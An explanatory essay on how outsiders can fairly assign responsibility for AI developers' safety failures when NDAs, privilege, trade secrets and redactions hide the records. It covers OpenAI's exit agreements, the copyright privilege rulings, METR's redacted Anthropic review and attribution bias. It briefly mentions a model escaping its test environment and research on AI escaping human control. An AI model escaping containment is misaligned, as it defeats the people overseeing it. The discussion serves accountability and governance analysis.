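# Attributing organizational safety failures when the key facts are confidential

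## What it means to hold an AI developer responsible

Companies that develop advanced AI systems test them for dangerous behaviour, and sometimes a test itself does damage. Suppose a test goes wrong and another business loses money, but non-disclosure agreements and legal privilege keep the developer's internal emails confidential. What can an outsider say about the engineer on call, the executive in charge, the board and the company? Calling any of them responsible is an attribution, a claim that ties an outcome to a particular person, body, rule or condition. Such a claim can be true in one sense of "responsible" and false in another, and an outsider who mixes the senses may use evidence for a minor claim to support a serious one.

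### Four senses of the word

The usual way of separating the senses of "responsible" comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyzes in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he held the winter storms responsible. The courts found him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

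Causal responsibility means having made a difference to the outcome, whether or not blame is due, so a storm or a faulty cable can have it. Role responsibility means having held the duty to prevent, detect or stop the outcome. Hart included informal arrangements, such as two mountaineers agreeing that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Culpability, which Hart called moral liability, means deserving blame, given what one knew, could have known and was able to do. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can impose a penalty or order payment.

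Hart also used "responsibility" to mean the capacity to understand and control one's own conduct. This sense seldom matters for employees, but it matters for AI models. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) starts from Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires someone who can explain their conduct to a forum and face consequences. Nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. So although "the model did it" may correctly identify the cause, it doesn't establish who had the duty, who deserves blame or who must pay.

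The four senses of responsibility can apply to different parties, as an invented case shows. A developer tests whether its model can handle purchasing for a chemical supplier, using a copy of the supplier's ordering system. The copy crashes, and the engineer on call follows written instructions to switch the test to a backup address. That address belongs to the live system, and the model places 400 real orders. The engineer's switch caused the loss, since the model would not have placed real orders without it. The head of testing had a duty to check the backup address before each run and did not. An executive had read a warning about the address two weeks earlier but postponed the repair until after a product launch, so the heaviest blame probably falls on the executive. The developer must pay for the loss under its contract with the supplier.

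If the e-mails are sealed, the supplier's records still show the orders and their timing, the contract is still enforceable, and the developer may have published a policy that says whose job the check was. But the warning to the executive is in the sealed file, so an outsider sees only that an engineer threw a switch and that a company owes money. The outsider would see the same thing if nobody had sent the warning, in which case the executive might be blameless. Culpability depends on what people knew and what else they could have done, and internal e-mails mostly record those facts, so secrecy impairs judgments of blame far more than judgments of cause or duty.

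In that situation the engineer is at serious risk of being blamed unfairly. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) uses Elish's term for this danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which people misattribute a failure to a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. The misplaced blame protects the system's reputation and harms the operator.

### Many hands, and sometimes none

In real organizations, many more people contribute to an outcome than in the invented case. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming everyone together. He argued that individuals can still be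 responsible, depending on whether their act or omission was a cause and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Holding an AI developer responsible depends largely on which excuses we accept. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an organization, where employees are easily replaced. But as Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility*, if this excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others in turn, leaving no one responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been sufficient to produce that outcome. Ignorance is not an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. Executives who did not foresee a particular slip can still be held responsible if they should have known that slips of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast.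 Outsiders can sometimes apply this standard even when e-mails stay confidential, because launch dates and bonus schemes may become public. Such evidence can support a claim about what an executive should have known, but not about what the executive actually knew.

Thompson also asks for precision about the outcome. Probably no individual is responsible for all the harm of an oil spill, but particular people may well be responsible for skipping the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the invented case, "the supplier's losses" is too broad to identify anyone responsible, while "nobody checked the backup address" points to a specific office.

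Some philosophers think that several people can together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call such an outcome a responsibility void, a term they introduced in 2011. The standard example is a committee that votes on separate criteria. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, use a committee that interviews academics, and the same arithmetic applies to an imaginary safety committee that releases a model only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

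| | Tests passed? | Safeguards hold? | Monitoring ready? | Fit for release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a committee votes on several questions to decide whether to release a model, and the result is release even though every member thinks the model is unfit. The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded from cases like this that no member is responsible for the decision. Braham and van Hees disagree. They hold a person responsible if that person can act intentionally, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that made such a contribution less likely. Each member could have voted no on every question. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that this reply works as long as insincere voting is permissible, and that it extends to any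 procedure in which an additional yes vote can only help the case for release. Under some other procedures, there can be outcomes for which no member is responsible even when insincere voting is permissible.

The condition is hard to grant for a safety committee, because a reviewer who records a passed test as failed in order to stop a release has falsified a safety finding. Pettit's verdict therefore looks stronger here than it does for a hiring panel. But there is no responsibility void if we also consider whoever wrote a rule under which members could never vote on the release itself. Thompson calls this design responsibility, and thinks anyone reviewing a failure should ask who designed the flawed process or failed to redesign it.

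Braham and van Hees describe another kind of responsibility void, in which everyone involved held a false but justified belief. They first dismissed it as too peculiar to matter in committees, but later conceded that this dismissal is less convincing elsewhere. An outsider should keep this possibility in mind when AI systems behave in ways no one has seen before.

Their main theorem is that if a decision procedure never leaves a void, and everyone responsible for an outcome is always responsible for the same features of it, then one person can dictate the result. Any organization without such a dictator has to tolerate voids or divided responsibility. So the demand to hold one person responsible for the whole failure usually rests on a mistake about how organizations work, and a fair attribution will more often list several people who each answer for a different part.

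### The company as an agent

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, surveys possible gaps such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, where individuals were responsible for the crash but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. One response is to hold the company itself responsible. The philosopher Peter French argued in the 1980s that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart and rules for deciding. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains his view that this structure subordinates and combines individuals' acts and intentions into a decision of the corporation, making it an agent in its own right. Christian List and Pettit reach a similar conclusion by considering committees. They argue that a committee's verdict belongs to no member, so there must be a group agent to hold responsible for it.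 Pettit warns that if group agents escape responsibility, "the door will open to abuses".

Critics answer that a collective only ever aggregates its members' agency. Thompson is concerned less with the metaphysics than with the effect on members. If only the organization is responsible, then its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did, and the manager who overrode a warning is judged the same as the clerk who filed it. The approach also does not spare individuals, since they bear the consequences of a sanction. Thompson would still fine companies, which he notes does not require deciding whether they are moral agents, but he objects to sanctioning only the organization.

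When records are sealed, the company is often the only party an outsider can safely name. The statement "the company failed" may be fair, but it could describe either one executive suppressing a warning or forty people doing their jobs properly under bad rules. Readers tend to assume whichever version they already believe.

### Where a developer can fail

At the lower levels of an AI developer, staff build the tests and respond to alarms, and managers set deadlines and choose which faults to fix. The structure above them varies by company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a 2025 policy on severe risks that OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach. Under this policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. A bad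 release could therefore follow from poor advice or from good advice that executives rejected, and the public could not tell which from the release alone.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's structure, notes that the nonprofit above the company can act through the board committee to require measures up to halting a model's release. It also notes that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had delayed releases. The committee would therefore find it hard to claim later that it lacked the power to do so. The OpenAI Foundation lists Bret Taylor as chair of both its own board and the company's, so a sentence about "the board" needs to specify which one. At Anthropic, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it rests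 partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that the company adds to what already exists.

Such charts go out of date. The blogger Alex Goryachev, relaying a Financial Times report of August 2026, writes that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and spread the work across other teams. Anyone who assigns role responsibility needs to know the arrangement in force on the day of the failure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record a named owner for every consequential decision, along with who challenged it beforehand, so that decisions made in committees can still be traced. It says explicitly that the named person should not answer for the failure of a whole institution.

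Investors and regulators can fail as well. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors' valuations more often reflect speed than risk. Thompson's example of a regulator's failure is the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 BP spill. The agency was also responsible for promoting the industry, and he thinks its officials may be as much to blame as many at BP. AI developers must now produce some safety documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, serves as the framework required by California law and as the company's public safety summary under the European Union's code of practice.

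Unlike the other layers, competition is not a person or an organization. It can be a cause, as the storms were for the captain, but it has no duties and deserves no blame. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research, and that an executive had said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Using competition as an excuse mixes two arguments. Thompson rejects the first, "A rival would have done it anyway", because every rival could say the same. The second, "We had only bad options", is better, and he treats it as a reason to specify which alternatives were realistically available. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that no company can slow the others. Each company could still record who decided what without waiting for the others.

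### Who is asking, and what a mistake costs

Historians can wait for the archives to open, so they face little pressure to guess. But their findings come too late to compensate anyone or prevent a similar failure, and if they get the story wrong, later organizations learn the wrong lesson. Regulators have to act while the danger may still be present, but they can compel evidence. Analysts, including journalists and independent researchers, lack that power and have to speak while the public and lawmakers are still making up their minds.

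A false accusation harms the person named, who may have signed an agreement that forbids a reply. It also leaves the real cause in place, and people who see it learn to protect themselves, like the surgeon in Rosenbacke and colleagues' example who keeps his death rate down by refusing high-risk patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging a decision by whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, rather than by its outcome. This is a good standard, but outsiders can seldom apply it because the records they would need are confidential.

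A false acquittal leaves the victims without redress and the same people working under the same rules. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a milder example of the damage. It interviewed hundreds of people and read top-secret documents, but chose to blame no individual. One co-chair later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this choice weakened the reforms. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that information "was not shared", so nobody could tell from its report which offices to redesign. He does not insist on publishing names, but he thinks reformers need to know who made which decisions to tell how much of the failure came from the people and how much from the structure around them.

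How much a false acquittal matters relative to a false accusation depends on who is judging. A regulator that can demand the e-mails has little excuse for clearing someone for lack of evidence, and it can order a dangerous practice to stop before deciding who is to blame. An analyst cannot test an accusation, so has more reason to fear making a false one. In the case of the 400 orders, the analyst can report the engineer's switch if the supplier's records show it, and can describe the duties of the executive's office and what the board had the power to stop. But the analyst can assign blame only conditionally, by saying that postponing the repair was culpable if the executive had read a warning about the backup address.

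## How NDAs, privilege and redaction decide what outsiders see

In the case of the 400 orders, outsiders might be unable to see the warning to the executive for several reasons. The engineer who wrote it may have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The developer may regard it as a trade secret, or may have given a copy to the supplier's lawyers under a court order that forbids them to share it. These restrictions differ in who can lift them and what outsiders can still see. The table shows how they usually work under American law.

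| Instrument | What it covers | Who can lift it | How long it lasts | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Information specified in the contract | The company; statutes override it in part | As the contract provides, often indefinitely | The person's job and departure, and anything already public |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, even if true | The party it protects; statutes override it in part | As the contract provides, sometimes for life | Neutral or friendly remarks |
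| Attorney-client privilege | Confidential communications made to get or give legal advice | The client; a court, if an exception applies | Indefinitely | The underlying facts |
| Work product | Material prepared because of expected litigation | The client or lawyer; a court, if the other side badly needs the factual parts | Usually beyond the end of the case | The underlying facts and original documents |
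| Trade-secret law | Valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to hide | The owner; a court can compel limited disclosure | As long as the secret holds | Finished products, and whatever rivals work out for themselves |
| Protective order | Documents exchanged in a lawsuit | The court | Usually beyond the end of the case | Public filings and most trial exhibits |
| Negotiated redaction | Passages that a company may strike from an outsider's report | The company | Until the company relents | Conclusions, and sometimes a description of the gap |

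### What OpenAI's departing staff signed

AI developers have good reason to make their staff sign NDAs. Engineers handle model weights, customer data and details of security systems, and no company could give them that access if they were free to publish it all when they left. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids even criticism based entirely on public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the restrictions lasted for life. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it," she wrote, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. So outsiders who noticed that former staff rarely criticized the company could not tell whether they were content or had signed an agreement to stay silent.

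The terms were unusual because of the penalty. Someone who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to Willison, Piper thought this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat "egregious and unusual".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and apologized for the provision, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published leaked papers, including April 2023 incorporation documents, signed by Altman, that gave sweeping powers to the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* suggested, based on these papers, that Altman did know. His signature shows that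 he had a duty to know what the documents contained, which he had already conceded, but it does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many papers without reading them closely.

OpenAI reversed its policy within days. It told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to drop those terms from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from them, unless the company had made the same promise in return. Former staff still had to protect confidential information, so a former safety researcher could now say that managers had ignored a warning but could not publish the warning itself.

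Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used such clauses in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic had not tied the clauses to vested equity.

### What a bound employee may still tell, and to whom

Some disclosures are legal even if an NDA forbids them. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to SEC staff, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. The SEC first punished a company for restrictive confidentiality terms in 2015. The military contractor KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000,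 although the SEC knew of no witness silenced by the statement.

In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the same rule. The rule protects only reports about securities law violations. It would cover an employee who reported that a developer had misled investors about its safety work, but probably not one who reported a reckless test that misled nobody.

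California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report any suspected breach of the law to a public agency or to someone inside the company with power to act. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The same employees may also report breaches of SB 53 itself. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

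The case of the 400 orders would fall far below SB 53's catastrophe threshold. An engineer who told the attorney general about the postponed repair would have to show reasonable cause to suspect that someone had broken the law.

Since 2016, federal law has also given employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report a suspected violation of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who tell regulators, Congress or their own company about a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if it breaks no law.

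None of this helps an employee who takes a document to a newspaper or a private safety group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects such disclosures and thought there probably should not be one. Bullock was commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with a private safety group. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that the researchers deny having gone outside their mandates.

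A decent argument supports Bullock's position. Anyone can set up a safety group, and a private group has neither a regulator's duty of confidentiality nor its accountability. But private groups have much of the expertise needed to tell whether a technical warning is serious, which a public agency may lack. An employee who wants an expert opinion before accusing anyone has to find it inside the company or risk going outside.

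### What lawyers can keep back

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between client and lawyer that are meant to be confidential, are kept confidential, and are made to get or give legal advice. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), a ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, restates this test. The test is harder to apply to a company than to an individual, because somebody has to decide which employees count as the client.

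In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court considered which employees' communications with company lawyers are privileged. Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials. Upjohn's general counsel sent managers a questionnaire about such payments and interviewed dozens of employees, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and often have the facts that its lawyers need.

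The Court also held that the privilege protects communications, not the facts communicated. In the case of the 400 orders, the supplier's lawyers could ask the engineer under oath when the switch to the backup address took place, but not what the engineer had told the developer's lawyers about it. The original warning would not become privileged just because the executive later forwarded it to counsel. This limit helps people who can compel testimony. It does little for analysts, who cannot compel it and could have learned many of the facts only from the communications.

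The privilege belongs to the company, and its current management decides whether to waive it. Lawyers conducting internal interviews therefore warn employees that they represent only the company. The company may later give an engineer's interview to prosecutors, but the engineer has no right to release it to answer an accusation. This increases the risk that the person operating the system takes the blame.

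The leading decision on privilege in internal investigations also involved KBR, the contractor from the SEC case. Harry Barko, a former employee, alleged that KBR had defrauded the government over contracts in Iraq, and sought the files of the company's own inquiry. The trial judge ordered KBR to produce them, reasoning that defence regulations would have required an inquiry whether or not the company wanted legal advice. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a federal appeals court disagreed. It held that the files were privileged because legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, even though people who weren't lawyers did many of the interviews. Some other courts require legal advice to be the primary purpose. Under either test, a developer that puts lawyers in charge from the start has a good chance of keeping its account of an accident private.

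The related protection for work product covers notes, drafts and analyses prepared because litigation is expected. A judge may order the release of factual material if an opponent badly needs it and cannot get it elsewhere without undue hardship. Judges almost never order the release of the lawyers' opinions about the case.

The case for legal privilege is stronger than outsiders like to admit. If a plaintiff could read every answer that an engineer gave to the company's lawyer, engineers would say less, lawyers would advise on worse information, and some executives would prefer not to ask at all. Without privilege, some of the company's files would never exist. But this argument does not justify using lawyers to shield a safety review that the company would have written anyway.

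A client waives attorney-client privilege by voluntarily disclosing a protected communication. Most American courts hold that disclosing it to a regulator waives the privilege for everyone else too, so a developer that wants to cooperate has a reason to hesitate. A client that relies on legal advice as a defence also cannot withhold that advice. Under the crime-fraud exception, a party seeking privileged documents must show probable cause that the communication furthered a crime or fraud and that the client intended it to further or conceal the wrongdoing. Judges used this exception in the 1990s to order the disclosure of some of the tobacco companies' legal files.

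### The deleted books

The copyright litigation against OpenAI tested most of these rules at once. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. The company made two datasets from the books, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. The authors who sued wanted to know why OpenAI deleted them, because a finding of wilful infringement can raise damages to $150,000 per work.

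OpenAI's lawyers wrote in March 2024 that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025 its associate general counsel, Michael Trinh, testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's lawyers then stopped him from saying more. That June the company tried to withdraw its statements about non-use. In July it told the authors that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

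Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived its privilege because it had disclosed one of the reasons it now called privileged, kept changing its position, and put its own good faith in dispute by denying wilful infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that Wang thought it irrelevant that OpenAI had said it would not rely on any particular privileged message, because the company was still using privilege to block all inquiry into its state of mind. The order required OpenAI to produce the messages and let the authors suing it question its in-house lawyers, according to JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved*.

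Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that District Judge Sidney Stein called OpenAI's wavering "not a good look" at a hearing in January. But on 6 February Stein set Wang's order aside. He found that the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had disclosed nothing privileged. He called its later formulations "inartful" but found that it had always claimed privilege over the lawyers' communications themselves. He also held that a defendant does not claim good faith merely by denying an accusation that the other side must prove. OpenAI can dispute the facts, but it would again risk having to disclose the messages if its employees testified that they believed their conduct was lawful.

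Both judges rejected the crime-fraud argument. Wang, who had read a sample of the messages in private, reasoned that any talk of deletion came after the alleged piracy and so could not have furthered it. Deleting the datasets amid legal uncertainty was also not enough to establish the crime-fraud exception.

The public therefore knows that OpenAI trained models on pirated books and later deleted the books, and that lawyers took part in the decision, but not what the lawyers advised. They may have told the company to get rid of damaging evidence or to stop keeping books it had no right to keep. Wang wrote that the messages were "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). That deserves some weight, since Wang had seen a sample and Stein's reasons for reversing the order concerned waiver, not the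 messages' content. But Wang made the remark in a dispute over discovery, and no court has treated it as a finding of wilfulness.

Stein also said OpenAI's lawyers acted improperly when they told Trinh not to answer a question about non-privileged facts. So a company may claim more privilege than the law allows, and outsiders will seldom learn of it unless someone can afford to challenge the claim in court.

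### Trade secrets and sealed court files

Privilege protects a client's relationship with a lawyer, while trade-secret law covers any information that has commercial value because rivals lack it. For an AI developer, that may include training methods and test scores for unreleased models. No one checks whether information qualifies as a trade secret until someone sues. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

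A lawsuit can force an organization to disclose trade secrets, but usually under a protective order. The order lets the other side read the documents but not share their contents, and it may restrict the most sensitive files to outside lawyers. In large cases, the parties typically draft the order and mark their own documents confidential, and the judge reviews a marking only if someone objects. The public has a stronger claim to documents used to argue a motion than to documents the parties only exchange, and a still stronger claim to trial exhibits. If a case settles before trial, most of the evidence therefore stays with people who aren't allowed to discuss it.

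Some of that evidence should stay confidential. An exact account of how a model got out of its test environment would help the next attacker. Personnel files and customer records contain private information about people who have done nothing wrong.

### A report with its evidence removed

Outside reviewers now see some of the information that AI developers keep confidential. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access to scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the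 redacted material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says in its opening statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and acknowledges that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide.

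Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers can see this conclusion and that much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they cannot test it. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, states that no redacted information was important to the reviewers' conclusions except where they noted it. Without such a statement, the two reports might look equally well supported.

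Public wording can also mislead without being false. In a public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

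A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

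Byrne has the stronger argument, because courts already use protective orders to separate disclosure from publication. Anthropic's reason is still serious. If faster AI research is dangerous, a document that would help rivals speed up their research is dangerous too, and each new reader makes a leak more likely. But confidential review works best when the reviewer applies an agreed standard, as an accountant does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. A committee that received the full report in confidence could check METR's reasoning, but other researchers still could not improve on it.

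### What gets through the filter

NDAs, privilege and redaction mostly hide what people told one another, and are much worse at hiding what happened. An NDA may stop a head of safety from explaining a resignation, but outsiders can still see that the job is vacant. Privilege can keep a company's legal advice private, but its product launches and announcements are public. Outsiders therefore learn fairly reliably about departures, official statements and, once someone outside the company notices them, outcomes. They mostly don't learn what limits people worked under, what advice they received or what objections they raised.

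In the case of the 400 orders, suppose the executive postponed the repair because the company's lawyers had said altering the system would destroy evidence in another lawsuit. Or suppose the executive asked for an immediate repair and the board refused. Either fact would change how much blame the executive deserves. But the first would be in a privileged memo and the second in confidential board minutes, and the executive may have no right to release either. Secrecy that protects the company can therefore harm someone who worked for it.

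Before May 2024, criticizing OpenAI after leaving could put a lot of money at risk, so the former employees who did it publicly were an unusual group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing the exit agreement, said publicly that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Colleagues with the same doubts may have signed and kept quiet, and others may have left with no doubts. An outsider who hears only from people like Kokotajlo cannot tell how common their view was.

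Companies can also choose which parts of their privileged material to publish. In 1987 a federal appeals court in New York considered a book in which Claus von Bülow's lawyer had described some of their privileged conversations. It held that publishing part of a conversation outside court waives the privilege only for that part. A developer can thus release a favourable passage from its lawyers' findings and withhold the rest, so long as it does not rely on that passage in litigation. OpenAI, for instance, published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of its 2023 board crisis, but not the review itself. In the remaining record, people's reasons for acting are mostly either missing or the ones their company chose to give.

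## Why observers blame character when circumstances are hidden

When the record omits the reasons for an act, people tend to supply their own. An outsider who learns that an engineer switched a test to a live ordering system, but not that the engineer was following written instructions, may well decide that the engineer was careless. This is an example of the fundamental attribution error, Lee Ross's 1977 name for the tendency to explain others' conduct by their character and to give too little weight to their circumstances. Many researchers prefer the term "correspondence bias", partly because, as Russell (1992) notes in the master's thesis *The Correspondence Bias*, nobody can show that a judgment is an error without an accepted standard to compare it with.

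### Assigned essays and an unfair quiz

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, found the effect unexpectedly while testing a theory that predicted more careful reasoning. They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay that either defended or attacked Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some students read that the writer had chosen the side freely, and others that an exam question had required it. Each student then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). In a second experiment, they presented the essay as a draft speech for a college debate, and told some students that the debater had chosen the side and others that the team's adviser had assigned it.

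| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, free choice | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam, assigned side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate, free choice | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate, assigned side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

If an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer's beliefs, the difference for assigned essays should be zero. In both experiments it was about half the difference for freely chosen ones, so the students only partly allowed for the assignment. They understood the set-up. In the debate experiment, those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

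The students also gave debaters little credit for resisting an instruction. Some read a balanced speech by a debater whose adviser had ordered an attack on Castro. They thought this debater no more favourable to Castro than one who had defended Castro on orders. Carleton College has more than 20 years of classroom results from a similar exercise with essays on school vouchers. Most of its students still think the writers favour whichever side the instructor gave them.

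In *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (1977), Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz replaced the essay with a quiz. In each pair of students, a randomly chosen questioner wrote ten hard general-knowledge questions, and the other student, the contestant, tried to answer them. Contestants got about four right. Observers of a re-enacted quiz rated the questioners' general knowledge at about 82 out of 100 and the contestants' at about 49. The questioners, who knew how they had chosen the questions, rated both players as roughly average.

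A questioner who picks the topics can avoid revealing what they don't know. A company that chooses which of its documents to publish has a similar advantage over a former employee, who may not be free to reply.

### Where the allowance for circumstances goes wrong

Gilbert and Malone (1995) argue in *The Correspondence Bias* that several different mistakes produce the same bias. To judge someone fairly, an observer has to notice the person's situation, know how people usually behave in it, see correctly what the person did, and draw no conclusion about character if the situation would lead most people to do the same.

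Many circumstances are hard to notice because they have no visible form. A threat or an unwritten rule may exist only in the minds of the people it constrains. When a constraint works through someone's beliefs, observers need to know how the situation looked to that person. If the engineer thought that the backup address led to another copy of the ordering system, knowing that it actually led to the live one doesn't help observers much.

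Observers who know about the pressure may still underestimate it. In a 1980 study by Steven Sherman, nearly three quarters of students predicted they would refuse an experimenter's request to write an essay against their own views. Most students who get such a request agree. People who wrongly imagine they would have refused will see compliance as a sign of weak character.

Knowing about the pressure can even make the conduct look worse. Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel showed people a silent film of a woman being interviewed. Viewers who were told beforehand that the topic was sex saw more anxiety in her ambiguous behaviour than the topic could explain, and judged her an anxious person. Viewers who learned the topic only afterwards properly took it into account. Similarly, an outsider who knows that a product launch was close may read "let's look at this next month" in an executive's e-mail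 as contempt for safety, then decide that no deadline could excuse it.

Finally, people seem to judge character quickly and correct for circumstances only with effort. Gilbert and colleagues showed observers a video of a nervous woman, with subtitles giving the topics she had to discuss. Observers with no other task made allowance for embarrassing topics when judging her, but those who had to memorize the topics did not, even though they were rehearsing the information they needed. A reporter racing to publish may therefore mention the commercial pressure on an engineer and still write as if the engineer had been careless.

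### Blaming whoever was in charge

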